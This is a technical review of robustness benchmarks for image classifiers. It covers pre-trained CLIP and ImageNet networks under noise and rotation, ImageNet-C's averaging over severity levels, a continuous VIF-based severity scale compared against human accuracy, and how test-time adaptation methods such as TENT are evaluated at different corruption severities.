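The results for Gaussian noise and rotation probably differ because noise only hides parts of a digit, so features that a network can still use under strong noise are also present under weak noise. Rotation moves every stroke, and a network can learn upright digits and digits at 80° as two separate sets of shapes without learning anything about those in between. After training at 0° and 80°, a higher shift degree also no longer means a greater distance from the training data, because digits turned by 40° are furthest from it.

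The results for rotation and low light show that accuracy need not fall steadily as the shift grows once the training data include a strong shift. A benchmark that tests only the strongest level can therefore miss a model's worst performance, and a model that passes it may still fail at milder levels. Most domain generalisation algorithms helped a little with rotation, but only some helped with the noisy digits and the dark photos, and by a very small margin.

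### Pre-trained networks

The networks so far learned only from a small dataset. Developers often start instead from a network already trained on a large one, hoping that its features are more robust. Li and colleagues tested two kinds of pre-trained network. One kind had learned to sort ImageNet photos into 1,000 categories. The other was CLIP, an OpenAI model that had learned to match images with their captions. The researchers adapted both kinds by linear probing, which leaves the network unchanged and fits a linear classifier to its outputs, and compared them with networks trained from scratch on the new task.

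They used the noisy digits, the rotated digits (now up to 100°) and two new datasets with photos of 15 kinds of bird from ImageNet. NoisyImageNet15 adds noise on the same scale as the digits. LR-ImageNet15 lowers the resolution by a fifth with each degree and then enlarges the photo again, so that at degree 10 a photo 256 pixels wide has the detail of one about 27 pixels wide. The table gives the accuracy (%) of ResNet-50 networks whose linear classifier was fitted to clean images only:

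| Test data | Pre-training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy digits | ImageNet | 98.4 | 39.8 | 24.8 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Noisy digits | CLIP | 98.1 | 55.4 | 35.9 | 21.1 | 15.8 | 13.0 | 12.1 |
| Rotated digits | ImageNet | 98.5 | 97.3 | 94.7 | 80.3 | 55.0 | 38.6 | 34.3 |
| Rotated digits | CLIP | 98.2 | 96.6 | 93.4 | 69.6 | 44.8 | 38.0 | 34.2 |
| Noisy birds | ImageNet | 97.7 | 92.7 | 85.5 | 61.7 | 37.1 | 23.9 | 17.2 |
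| Noisy birds | CLIP | 93.8 | 87.7 | 77.4 | 46.5 | 26.5 | 16.0 | 12.4 |
| Low-resolution birds | ImageNet | 97.9 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 84.1 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 32.9 |
| Low-resolution birds | CLIP | 93.5 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 83.0 | 71.3 | 49.2 | 27.3 |

CLIP and the network trained from scratch were equally good on clean digits, but CLIP lost 43 points at the first degree of noise. Li and colleagues report that the gap between the two grew by more than 40 points in this step, so the network trained from scratch must have lost less than 3. With a different architecture, the vision transformer ViT-B/32, CLIP lost 9 points and the ImageNet network lost 29.

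The gap grew until the noise reached a moderate degree. At degree 10, both pre-trained ResNet-50 networks are close to the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. A developer who tested only at that degree could learn that they fail under extreme noise, but not that they already fail under noise that barely affects the network trained from scratch.

The results for rotation differed from those for noise. Up to moderate angles, the pre-trained networks did slightly worse than those trained from scratch, but at large angles they did much better. Whether pre-training appears to make a model more robust therefore depends on whether a benchmark uses mild or strong rotations. The researchers suspect that noise and rotation gave different results because Gaussian noise is very rare in the pre-training data, while rotated objects are more common.

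The failure under mild noise comes at least partly from the linear classifier rather than the pre-trained features. Fitting the classifier to digits of degrees 0 and 1, instead of clean digits alone, raised the accuracy of the ImageNet ResNet-50 from 39.8% to 97.3% at degree 1 and from 24.8% to 90.2% at degree 2, which the classifier had still not seen. The network was the same in both cases, so its outputs must already have contained the necessary information. The classifier fitted to clean digits evidently relied on outputs that noise disturbs.

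The extra training data also changes which pre-trained network is better. When trained on clean data only, CLIP leads the ImageNet network at every degree of noise from 1 to 10. When both are trained on degrees 0 and 1, the ImageNet network leads by 4 points at degree 2, the two are nearly tied at degree 3 (62.9% and 63.0%), and CLIP leads by 8 points at degree 4.

Adding a little noise to the training data can also help at some degrees and hurt at others. On noisy bird images, it raised the CLIP ResNet-50's accuracy from 46.5% to 50.0% at degree 4 but lowered it from 16.0% to 12.2% at degree 8. A developer who tested only up to degree 4 would have considered the added noise an improvement throughout.

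### Problems with the bird comparison

Li and colleagues write that the ImageNet networks are generally more robust than CLIP on the birds, and that the gap between them starts small and grows with the shift. This fits the results for ViT-B/32 on noisy birds, where the gap grows from 4 points on clean photos to 34 at degree 10. The other results are less regular. With ResNet-50, the gap on noisy birds peaks at 15 points at degree 4 and then shrinks to 5. On low-resolution birds, it shrinks from 4.4 points on clean photos to 0.2 at degrees 5 and 6 before widening again. The test sets contain only 750 photos, so differences of a point or two mean little.

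The comparison also favours the ImageNet networks because they had already learned to recognise these 15 kinds of bird from labelled photos, including those the researchers used to fit the linear classifiers. CLIP had no such training. The researchers do mention that the difference between the pre-training data and the new task affects the results.

This overlap probably distorts the first step of the curves too. The scores within the training range come from ImageNet's training photos, which the ImageNet networks had already seen, while the scores outside it come from validation photos that were new to them. On low-resolution birds, the ImageNet ViT-B/32 falls from 98.5% on clean photos to 94.2% at degree 1, and then by less than 2 points per degree up to degree 5. If the classifier's training data extend to degree 4, the network stays near 98% up to that degree and falls from 97.6% to 90.6%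 at degree 5. The drop moves with the boundary between seen and unseen photos, so much of it seems to come from the switch to unseen photos rather than from lower resolution. A scale meant to find a breaking point therefore can't include such a switch.

### Later evidence on pre-trained models

There seems to be no direct replication of these experiments, but later work bears on parts of them. One open question was whether linear probing caused the sensitivity to noise, since Li and colleagues tried no other method. It was a reasonable choice, because earlier work had found that linear probing can beat fine-tuning (further training of the whole network) when the pre-trained features are good and the shift is large.

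*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP, without any adaptation, did better than standard ImageNet models on natural shifts, such as photos from a different collection, but was no more robust to the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 pre-trained models on ImageNet photos with and without Gaussian noise. CLIP networks fine-tuned on ImageNet dropped in the ranking under noise, while networks of the same architecture trained in the ordinary way on labelled photos rose. CLIP's weakness under noise is therefore not limited to linear probing.

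Changes in rank exaggerate the difference, however, because the supervised networks mostly started lower. Four CLIP versions of the ViT-B/16 architecture lost 15 to 18 percentage points under noise, and four supervised versions lost 11 to 21. A better comparison is between two networks with almost the same accuracy on clean photos. With noise, the CLIP network fell from 85.3% to 67.1%, and the supervised one fell from 85.1% to 74.5%.

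Kim and colleagues also propose a different cause. Before an image enters a network, software subtracts a fixed number from each colour channel and divides the result by another. CLIP divides by about 0.27 and many supervised transformers by 0.5, so the same noise reaches CLIP almost twice as strong. The researchers fine-tuned six CLIP networks, some newer than OpenAI's original, on photos of pets. Under noise, the six scored between 54% and 76% with CLIP's usual constants and between 76% and 87% with the larger ones.

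That effect is large, but it doesn't explain everything. Two supervised networks scored 89% and 93% with the larger constants and lost at most one point when the researchers gave them CLIP's. Preprocessing also can't explain much of the gap on the noisy digits, because the networks trained from scratch used constants calculated from MNIST, whose pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.31, close to CLIP's 0.27.

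*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) gives some support to the idea that the pre-training data matter. Among the CLIP models it compares, the choice of training data strongly affected robustness on sketches and other stylised images but hardly affected it on natural photos. This fits the suspicion that CLIP is weak on kinds of images it has rarely seen, though nobody appears to have tested this for noise by adding noisy images to CLIP's pre-training data.

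Pre-trained models collapse on slightly noisy digits, but they don't fail on all artificial shifts. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), large pre-trained models did well on datasets with artificial shifts and were often less effective on real-world data.

Most of these studies report one score per dataset or one noise level, so they can't show where curves cross. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) comes closer by measuring how far each test set lies from the training data in the internal representation of fine-tuned models that answer questions about images. Accuracy tended to fall as this distance grew, with correlations of −0.63 for shifts in the questions, −0.74 for shifts in the images and −0.78 for both together. These results confirm the downward trend for newer models, but the datasets differ in kind as well as degree. Benchmarks for current models have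 also begun to vary the degree within one kind of shift. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) describes one of them, VLM-RobustBench, which applies many visual distortions at varying severities, though to a limited set of tasks.

The most direct recent evidence comes from *From Inference to Adaptation* (2026), which compares methods for adjusting a CLIP ViT-B/16 to corrupted images during testing. It reports results at each of the five severity levels of ImageNet-C and of two similar datasets of smaller photos, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Some methods change rank as severity increases. On CIFAR-10-C, SubTTA beats SAT at levels 1 to 4 (by 1.2 points at level 1) but trails it by 2.0 points at level 5. On ImageNet-C, BATCLIP beats SubTTA at levels 1 to 3 but trails it at levels 4 and 5.

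These gaps are far smaller than those on the noisy digits, and the results are reported without any measure of spread, so some of the crossovers could be due to chance. ORIGIN, the paper's new method, ranks first in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and level. The exception is level 1 of CIFAR-100-C, where SAT scores 0.8 points higher, contrary to the paper's claim that ORIGIN beats all the others at every level. A test at any one level would nearly always have been enough to choose correctly between ORIGIN and its rivals.

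## ImageNet-C and the average over five severity levels

ImageNet-C applies each corruption at five severity levels, which is enough to draw a rough performance curve for each corruption. Its standard score adds the five results together, so two models with very different curves can get the same score. Readers can see the difference only when researchers publish the results for each level.

### The corruptions and their levels

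To build the benchmark, Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote a program for each of the 15 corruptions and ran it on the 50,000 validation photos of ImageNet. Three corruptions are kinds of noise, four are kinds of blur, four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each program has five preset strengths, so the benchmark consists of 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Corruptions of the same strength still vary a little between images; for example, every photo gets its own fog cloud.

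The designers describe the levels as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". They wanted several levels because noise can be harmless or ruinous depending on its strength. They also ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, since this would make a model look more robust than it is. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning, which is why some later papers count 19.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of corruptions, weighted by their approximate real-world frequency. This is close to accuracy in use, the weighted sum U_f from the first section. However, the ImageNet-C score gives all five severity levels equal weight, as if severe corruptions were as common as mild ones.

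### From 75 error rates to one score

The calculation starts with E_f(s, c), the share of images that network f misclassifies under corruption c at severity s. Some corruptions are harder than others (fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does), so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The result is the corruption error:

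CE_c(f) = Σ_s E_f(s, c) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s, c)

Both sums run over levels 1 to 5. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions:

mCE(f) = (1/15) · Σ_c CE_c(f)

Researchers usually express both as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

For each corruption, ImageNet-C first sums a network's errors over the five severity levels, so a percentage point of error counts equally at every level within that corruption. If the network's errors at levels 1 and 5 were swapped, its corruption error would stay the same.

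Although a percentage point of error counts equally at every severity level, a developer who wants a low mCE still has most to gain at the severe levels, where errors are most common. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 50% of the images at level 1 and 95% at level 5. A network that halves AlexNet's error at level 1 takes 25 points off the summed error, while one that halves it at level 5 takes off 47.5.

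The second score, relative corruption error, measures how much accuracy a network loses rather than how many errors it makes:

Relative CE_c(f) = Σ_s [E_f(s, c) − E_f(clean)] / Σ_s [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

It subtracts the same clean error at every level, so severity disappears from this score too.

mCE and relative mCE can give opposite impressions of robustness. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error on clean photos fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE rose to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself had barely changed and that most of the drop in mCE came from better overall accuracy.

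The strongest levels may account for part of the high relative score. AlexNet classifies 56.5% of clean photos correctly and ResNet-50 classifies 76.1%. At a level where both score close to zero, ResNet-50 loses about 35% more accuracy than AlexNet because it started higher. It could lose less than AlexNet at mild levels and still have a relative score above 100. The averages are compatible with this pattern and with several others.

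These figures can also hide a crossover. DenseNet-121, a network with more connections between its layers, makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photos (25.6% against 23.9%) but has a lower mCE (73.4 against 76.7). So for at least one corruption, DenseNet-121 starts out worse and becomes better at some severity level, but neither mCE nor relative mCE shows which level.

### Two models with the same average

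Invented accuracies for a single corruption show how much one average can conceal:

| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (%) | 90 | 85 | 75 | 50 | 20 | 64 |
| Model B (%) | 72 | 68 | 64 | 60 | 56 | 64 |
| A minus B (points) | +18 | +17 | +11 | −10 | −36 | 0 |

A and B have the same corruption error, whichever network serves as the baseline. But A's worst-case performance over the five levels is 20% and B's is 56%, and their performance curves cross between levels 3 and 4. A also has a breaking point after level 3, while B declines by four points from each level to the next.

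Which model a user should prefer depends on how severely their images are corrupted. If all of them fall between levels 1 and 3, A is more accurate by at least 11 points. If they are a mix of levels 1 and 5, A is more accurate as long as fewer than a third are at level 5. A user who needs at least 50% accuracy at every level has to choose B.

The tie depends on where the benchmark's designers set the severity levels and on weighting those levels equally. Without level 5, A would average 75% and B 66%, while without level 1, A would average 57.5% and B 62%.

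Relative corruption error can break the tie, but it does so by using accuracy on clean images. Suppose A scores 92% on clean photos and B scores 74%. A then loses 28 points on average and B loses 10, so A's relative error is 2.8 times as high. A reader might conclude that B is much more robust, although A is more accurate at each of the first three severity levels.

### Published results by level

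Real models rarely differ as much as A and B, but published results contain crossovers and very uneven gains. *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) proposes a training method that alters photos with random filters, small warps and colour changes, then blends the results with the original. It compares this method with two earlier ones, AugMix and DeepAugment. AugMix blends photos with copies altered by simple edits such as shifts and shears, and DeepAugment runs photos through image-to-image networks with deliberately disturbed weights.

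Their main results are averages over all corruptions and levels, and an appendix lists each level separately. This table gives the differences in accuracy, in percentage points. A plus sign means that the method with PRIME is better. (ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.)

| Comparison | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME against AugMix, CIFAR-10-C | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +1.9 | +3.9 | +1.2 |
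| PRIME against AugMix, CIFAR-100-C | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.6 | +2.6 | +4.3 | +7.1 | +3.3 |
| PRIME against DeepAugment, ImageNet-100-C | −0.4 | +0.5 | +2.1 | +3.5 | +5.7 | +7.6 | +3.9 |
| PRIME against DeepAugment, ImageNet-C | +0.3 | −0.1 | +1.4 | +1.5 | +3.4 | +5.5 | +2.3 |
| DeepAugment with PRIME against DeepAugment with AugMix, ImageNet-100-C | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.7 | +0.9 | +2.2 | +5.6 | +1.7 |

PRIME's advantage grows with severity in every row. On CIFAR-10-C, the differences at levels 1 to 3 add up to zero, so the whole average gain comes from levels 4 and 5. In the other rows, those two levels account for 69% to 90% of the gain. Someone who expects only mild corruption on CIFAR-10 would gain little or nothing from choosing PRIME over AugMix, despite PRIME's better average.

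The gains are larger at high severity partly because there are more errors left to remove. But PRIME's relative advantage over AugMix on CIFAR-10-C also grows, from about 5% fewer errors at level 3 to 21% fewer at level 5.

The crossovers in the table are small. Modas and colleagues don't report the spread between training runs, and a difference of 0.1 to 0.3 points could easily be chance. The two larger crossovers are more credible because the clean results are consistent with them. PRIME trails AugMix by one point on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the combination of DeepAugment and PRIME trails its rival by 1.6 points on clean ImageNet-100 images.

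Modas and colleagues also varied the strength of PRIME's alterations. Accuracy on corrupted images peaked at about a fifth of the usual strength on CIFAR-10 and at about the usual strength on ImageNet-100. Up to that peak, stronger alterations raised accuracy on corrupted images but lowered it on clean ones. The accuracy on corrupted images is an average that weights all five severity levels equally, and a developer who tuned the strength for levels 1 and 2 alone would presumably choose a weaker setting. The benchmark's weighting can therefore influence how people train a model as well as how they judge it.

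*Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (Abreu, Vaska and Helus, 2022) shows a clearer crossover. It uses CIFAR-100-C, whose 100 classes form 20 larger groups, and measures how often a network's wrong answers at least fall in the right group. It compares ordinary training with a two-stage method that adds a stage before ordinary training. The added stage alters images so that the network confuses them with a similar class, and gives them labels split between the two classes.

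At level 1, the ordinary network made milder mistakes on 11 of the 19 corruptions and the two-stage network on the other 8. At level 5, the two-stage network made milder mistakes on 15 of the 19. Averaged over all corruptions, its mistakes were milder at every level except the lowest. This doesn't imply that the networks' ranking by accuracy also changes with the level, because the measure covers only the images that a network misclassifies.

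### A scale based on what people can see

Reporting each level separately shows performance only at the five preset strengths. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the possible range these strengths cover and compares networks with people across the full range.

They needed a scale other than the settings of the corruption programs, because the same setting can have different effects on different photos. Brightening a dark photo can make an object easier to see, while the same change hides the object in a photo that is already bright. Their scale uses Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a measure of image quality. VIF combines a statistical model of natural images with a simple model of human vision, and estimates how much information a person can extract from the corrupted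 photo as a fraction of what the original offers. The degree of visual change is

Δ_v = max(0, 1 − VIF)

It ranges from 0 (no loss of quality) to 1 (loss of all visual information). In one example, a trace of frost scores 0.005, a thick layer 0.71 and a nearly opaque layer 0.96.

For each corruption, Shen and colleagues drew program settings at random, with equal probability over the allowed range, and generated 50,000 test images. They then calculated Δ_v for each image, grouped images with similar values and measured accuracy in each group. Next they fitted a smooth curve that can only fall as Δ_v grows, starting from the network's accuracy on clean images. The final score is the area under this curve:

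R_a = ∫₀¹ s_a(v) dv

Here s_a(v) is the fitted accuracy at visual change v. The random settings spread the images unevenly over the scale of visual change, but the integral weights every degree of change equally. The uneven spread only makes the fitted curve less certain where there are few images.

To measure coverage, the researchers divided the scale into about 40 equal bins and counted a bin as covered if it contained at least 20 images:

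| Corruption | Covered by ImageNet-C (%) | Covered by the new test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4 | 97.4 |
| Defocus blur | 53.8 | 92.3 |
| Shot noise | 46.2 | 59.0 |
| Frost | 43.6 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6 | 87.2 |
| Impulse noise | 38.5 | 64.1 |
| Motion blur | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| Glass blur | 33.3 | 94.9 |

ImageNet-C has five times as many images per corruption, so its lower coverage comes from the preset strengths rather than the sample size. The gaps vary by corruption, with no defocus blur images below 0.2 or above 0.8 and almost no Gaussian noise images in the milder half of the scale. Even level 1 of Gaussian noise is a fairly strong visual change by this measure.

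The new test set also has gaps. Shot and impulse noise grow exponentially with the program's setting, so evenly drawn settings produce few mildly noisy images, and the score in that range depends on the fitted curve. The possible error is limited if accuracy falls steadily. If a gap covers 35% of the scale and accuracy drops from 90% to 80% across it, the area under the curve is uncertain by at most 3.5 points. The uncertainty would be much larger for a network whose accuracy collapses somewhere inside the gap.

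### Which comparisons change

Shen and colleagues tested 21 networks. Under Gaussian noise, two versions of NoisyMix, a method that trains on noisy and blended images, are almost tied on ImageNet-C, but the newer one scores higher on the continuous scale. SIN was trained on photos repainted in the style of artworks, and SIN_IN_IN was trained on ordinary photos as well. SIN scores higher than SIN_IN_IN on ImageNet-C but lower on the continuous scale.

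The researchers attribute both changes to the missing milder half of the noise range. This is plausible, particularly for the second pair. A network that tolerates mild noise scores close to its clean accuracy over that half, so including the milder half favors networks that do well on ordinary photos. ImageNet-C also distributes its images unevenly over the stronger half, which could contribute to the difference. The researchers chose the two pairs as examples, so we can't infer from them how often rankings change.

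For the comparison with people, 7,718 participants recruited online viewed photos for 200 milliseconds each and assigned each one to one of 16 categories, such as dog or car. They gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted photos and 50,000 on clean ones. Shen and colleagues mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories.

No network matched people's accuracy over the whole range of Gaussian noise. But the three best, DINOv2-giant, DeiT-B and a modified ConvNeXt-L, were more accurate than people above a visual change of 0.85. A benchmark would therefore have ranked these networks above people if it used only very strong noise, and below people if it used only milder noise.

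The result also depends on the measure. The same three networks matched or beat people over the entire range in consistency, which means giving the same answer before and after the corruption, whether or not it is right.

Under uniform noise, which draws its values evenly from a fixed range, DeiT-B is more accurate than DeiT-S, a smaller version of the same architecture, up to a visual change of about 0.8. Beyond that, DeiT-B's accuracy drops quickly and DeiT-S overtakes it. The networks also handle uniform and Gaussian noise about equally well below roughly 0.8, but above it they do better with uniform noise, while people do about equally well with both.

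Shen and colleagues use two scores that preserve some of this information. To get the first, they take the area between the curves where the human curve is higher, divide it by the total area under the human curve, and subtract the result from 1. The second is the area between the curves where the network's curve is higher, divided by the total area under the network's curve. If the first score is below 1 and the second is above 0, the curves must cross. Under uniform noise, DeiT-B has the better first score and DeiT-S has the better second score.

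The same method would show how the invented models A and B differ. Their averages are equal because B's total lead of 46 points over levels 4 and 5 offsets A's equal lead over levels 1 to 3. If B took the place of the human, A would score 0.86 on the first measure and 0.14 on the second.

### How much depends on the scale

VIF works only for changes to pixels, such as noise, blur and frost. It can't measure the severity of rotations, unusual viewpoints or a change from photographs to sketches, so the method doesn't extend to benchmarks like PACS.

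Giving every degree of visual change equal weight is also a choice. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that someone deploying a network in the Arctic may want to weight heavy snow more. With equal weights, the range above 0.85 makes up 15% of the score, even though people fail on many of those images. If the scale stopped at 0.8, DeiT-S would have no advantage over DeiT-B under uniform noise.

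An equally weighted average also depends on how the scale is spaced. Suppose one network's accuracy falls in a straight line from 100% at v = 0 to zero at v = 1, while another's is 50% throughout. Both have an area of 0.5 under the accuracy curve. If a researcher measured visual change by v² instead, the order of the images would stay the same, but the first network's area would shrink to one third while the second's stayed at 0.5.

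VIF agrees closely with people's judgements of image quality, which is a reason to prefer it to arbitrary program settings. But equal steps in VIF don't add equal difficulty, even for people. Their accuracy declines slowly at first, then much faster beyond a turning point that differs between dissimilar corruptions. The continuous scale is therefore most useful for plotting accuracy curves. The area under such a curve is still an average, but it covers the range of severity better than five levels do, and its weighting is explicit.

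In another experiment, Shen and colleagues trained two networks further on images corrupted by their method. An ordinary ResNet-50's score rose from 0.429 to 0.575 under frost and from 0.468 to 0.647 under glass blur. They take such gains as evidence that ImageNet-C misses a real gap in robustness, but this evidence is weak because a network trained on frost ought to improve on frost whatever the range of the benchmark. Comparing these networks with ones trained on ImageNet-C's five preset strengths would have been more informative.

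### ImageNet-C in 2025 and 2026

ImageNet-C is still widely used, although its corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to many models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web-scraped image collections already contain blur and JPEG artefacts, so a high score may mean only that a model was trained on images with the same corruptions. Their replacement benchmark uses six new kinds of distortion, and the best models match or beat the best human observers on them. This result is more favourable to models than the one from 2024, but both the distortions and the models are different.

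Their criticism also applies to the severity scale. A preset level describes how strongly a program has altered a photo, but how far the altered photo is from the training data depends on what the model was trained on. Level 3 of JPEG compression may be a large shift for a network trained on clean photos and no shift for one trained on images from the web.

Recent papers treat the five levels differently. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses 19 corruptions at all five levels. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), a study of classifiers that can decline to answer, keeps the levels separate but pools the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C into one test set per level. This preserves the effect of severity but hides differences between corruptions, which can be considerable. In tests by Modas and colleagues on CIFAR-10-C, PRIME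 beat AugMix by 7.6 points under Gaussian noise but trailed it by 1.5 points under defocus blur.

*COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark for finding camouflaged animals and objects, reports results at each severity level for its two most harmful corruptions. Two of the tested models, PFNet and ZoomNet, get much worse between levels 3 and 4 of blur, which an average over the levels would have hidden. The benchmark scores the overlap between an object's predicted and true outlines. At level 5 of motion blur, RobustCODLite scores 0.562 and SINet-v2 scores 0.439. Under Gaussian noise, the paper describes these two models as close at levels 1 and 2 and further apart at higher levels, but their scores differ by only 0.011 at level 5.

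Even separate results need care, because the same level can be harsher for one corruption than for another. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) combines four corruptions from ImageNet-C with six new ones that imitate faults in cameras and data transmission. The paper sets the new levels before testing any model, using two standard measures of image similarity to match the range of the original benchmark. At level 5, the new corruptions were still often harsher than the old ones, so the paper compares levels only within one type of corruption.

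A higher severity level can also reduce accuracy less than a lower one. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images, and reports results separately for low, middle and high severity. Averaged over nine models, glass blur lowers accuracy most at the low level and least at the high level, on both datasets tested. More generally, the paper reports only a weak to moderate correlation between visual severity and loss of accuracy, especially on questions that require reasoning.

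Any reversal between levels counts as a violation, however small, so some violations may depend on the particular questions in the test. The glass blur pattern is harder to dismiss because it appears in both datasets. Testing such a corruption only at the highest level would miss the worst-case performance.

Other researchers use only part of the scale. *SwordBench* leaves out level 5. It also reports that Gaussian noise visibly reduces CLIP's accuracy from level 3 and shot noise only from level 4, so a test at level 3 would have made shot noise look much less harmful than Gaussian noise. Many studies of test-time adaptation use only level 5, as *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) does, following earlier work. For the invented models, leaving out level 5 would put A ahead by 9 points, and using only level 5 would put B ahead by 36.

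## Test-time adaptation measured at the highest severity

In test-time adaptation, a deployed model adjusts to the data it receives, using neither labels nor its original training data. Many studies measure the benefit only at severity level 5, where an unadapted model does worst. Results at all five levels show that the benefit can be several times smaller under mild corruption, and that adaptation does more harm than good for a few corruptions.

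### Two ways to adapt

Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network on a standard scale. For each channel (one of the features a layer computes), the normalisation layer calculates

x′ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and an offset that the network learned in training. An ordinary network keeps using the μ and σ of its training data. If noise raises a channel's mean from 0 to 3, the next layers receive values unlike those they were trained on.

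The simpler method, BN-adapt (for batch normalisation), calculates μ and σ for each channel from a batch of test images and uses them instead of the training values. This centres the channel on 0 again. All learned weights stay the same, and nothing carries over to the next batch.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a learning step. Their method, TENT, first re-estimates the statistics as BN-adapt does. It then calculates the entropy of the probabilities p_c that the network assigns to the classes:

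H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

Entropy is low when the network puts nearly all the probability on one class. TENT averages the entropy over the batch and changes γ and β slightly to lower it. The new values apply from the next batch onwards. γ and β make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest don't change.

Lowering entropy can replace learning from labels because confident predictions are more often correct. But a network can also reach low entropy by assigning every image to the same class. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) shows this with two overlapping groups of points and a classifier that already separates them as well as possible. Minimising entropy moves the boundary until the classifier puts every point in one group, even though the test data have not shifted.

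### Level 5 as the usual test

Wang and colleagues reported results on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C only at level 5, and averaged those on ImageNet-C over the levels. Many later papers also put level 5 in their main tables. *SITA* (2021) does so "as is done in other recent works" and puts the other levels in an appendix. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) also reports level 5 in the main text and puts level 3 in an appendix. Level 5 is also the usual choice in continual adaptation, where a model adapts to one corruption after another without being reset. *AR-TTA* (2023) calls a sequence of level-5 corruptions standard, and *Controllable Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) adds a test in which severity rises and falls gradually.

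The practice continues in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a July 2026 survey that compares 23 adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C, all at level 5. The survey also warns that the standard protocol applies the worst corruption to the entire stream, which doesn't happen in real deployments.

### The same methods at all five levels

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested BN-adapt, TENT and EATA on all of CIFAR-10-C. EATA is a version of TENT that learns only from images that it classifies confidently and that differ from those it has already used. It also penalises large changes to the parameters.

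Each of the 75 conditions (one corruption at one level) has 10,000 images. The network was a WideResNet-28-10 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. Each method started every condition with a fresh copy of the network and processed the images in batches of 200. This table gives the average accuracy over the 15 corruptions, with TENT's benefit calculated from it:

| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
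|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted network (%) | 86.90 | 81.34 | 74.92 | 67.64 | 56.49 |
| BN-adapt (%) | 90.37 | 88.33 | 86.50 | 83.38 | 79.56 |
| EATA (%) | 90.41 | 88.39 | 86.55 | 83.48 | 79.69 |
| TENT (%) | 90.87 | 89.12 | 87.55 | 84.79 | 81.42 |
| TENT's gain over no adaptation (points) | 3.97 | 7.78 | 12.63 | 17.15 | 24.93 |
| Share of errors TENT removes (%) | 30 | 42 | 50 | 53 | 57 |

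The four rows of accuracies are in the same order at every severity level, so a benchmark fixed at any one level would rank the methods correctly by average accuracy. But it would give a wrong estimate of how much adaptation helps at other levels, since TENT's gain at level 5 is about six times its gain at level 1.

The ranking of two methods is stable over a range of shift degrees if their performance curves don't cross within that range, but the gap between the curves can still change. Results from level 5 alone can therefore show correctly which method is better and still mislead about how much better it is at lower levels.

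As with PRIME, TENT's gain grows with severity partly because there are more errors to remove. The gain grows sixfold between levels 1 and 5, while the share of errors that TENT removes roughly doubles.

Most of the benefit comes from the re-estimated statistics. BN-adapt alone accounts for 23.07 points of TENT's 24.93-point gain at level 5, and the entropy step adds the other 1.86. Guha Majumdar and Saha caution against ranking the three methods because the confidence intervals of their gains overlap. But the intervals are wide mainly because corruptions differ in how much any adaptation helps, which affects all three methods alike, so a paired comparison of TENT with BN-adapt would be more informative. The study also used only one network, so TENT's small lead may not carry over to others.

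### When the size of the gain decides

The size of the gain matters because adaptation takes time. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) measured 97 milliseconds per batch for TENT on a graphics card, compared with 39 for the same network without adaptation. If images arrive at a fixed rate, a slow method misses some of them. In one of their tests, a method's score is the share of batches it processes multiplied by its accuracy on them.

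Suppose that TENT keeps up with 80% of the batches, the unadapted network keeps up with all of them, and missed batches count as errors. If TENT's accuracy on the batches it processes is the same as in the table, it scores 65.1% at level 5, compared with 56.5% for the unadapted network. At level 4 the two are almost tied, at 67.8% and 67.6%. At level 3 TENT scores 70.0% and the unadapted network 74.9%, and at level 1 they score 72.7% and 86.9%. The ranking, which was stable across levels when missed batches were not counted, now reverses between levels 3 and 4.

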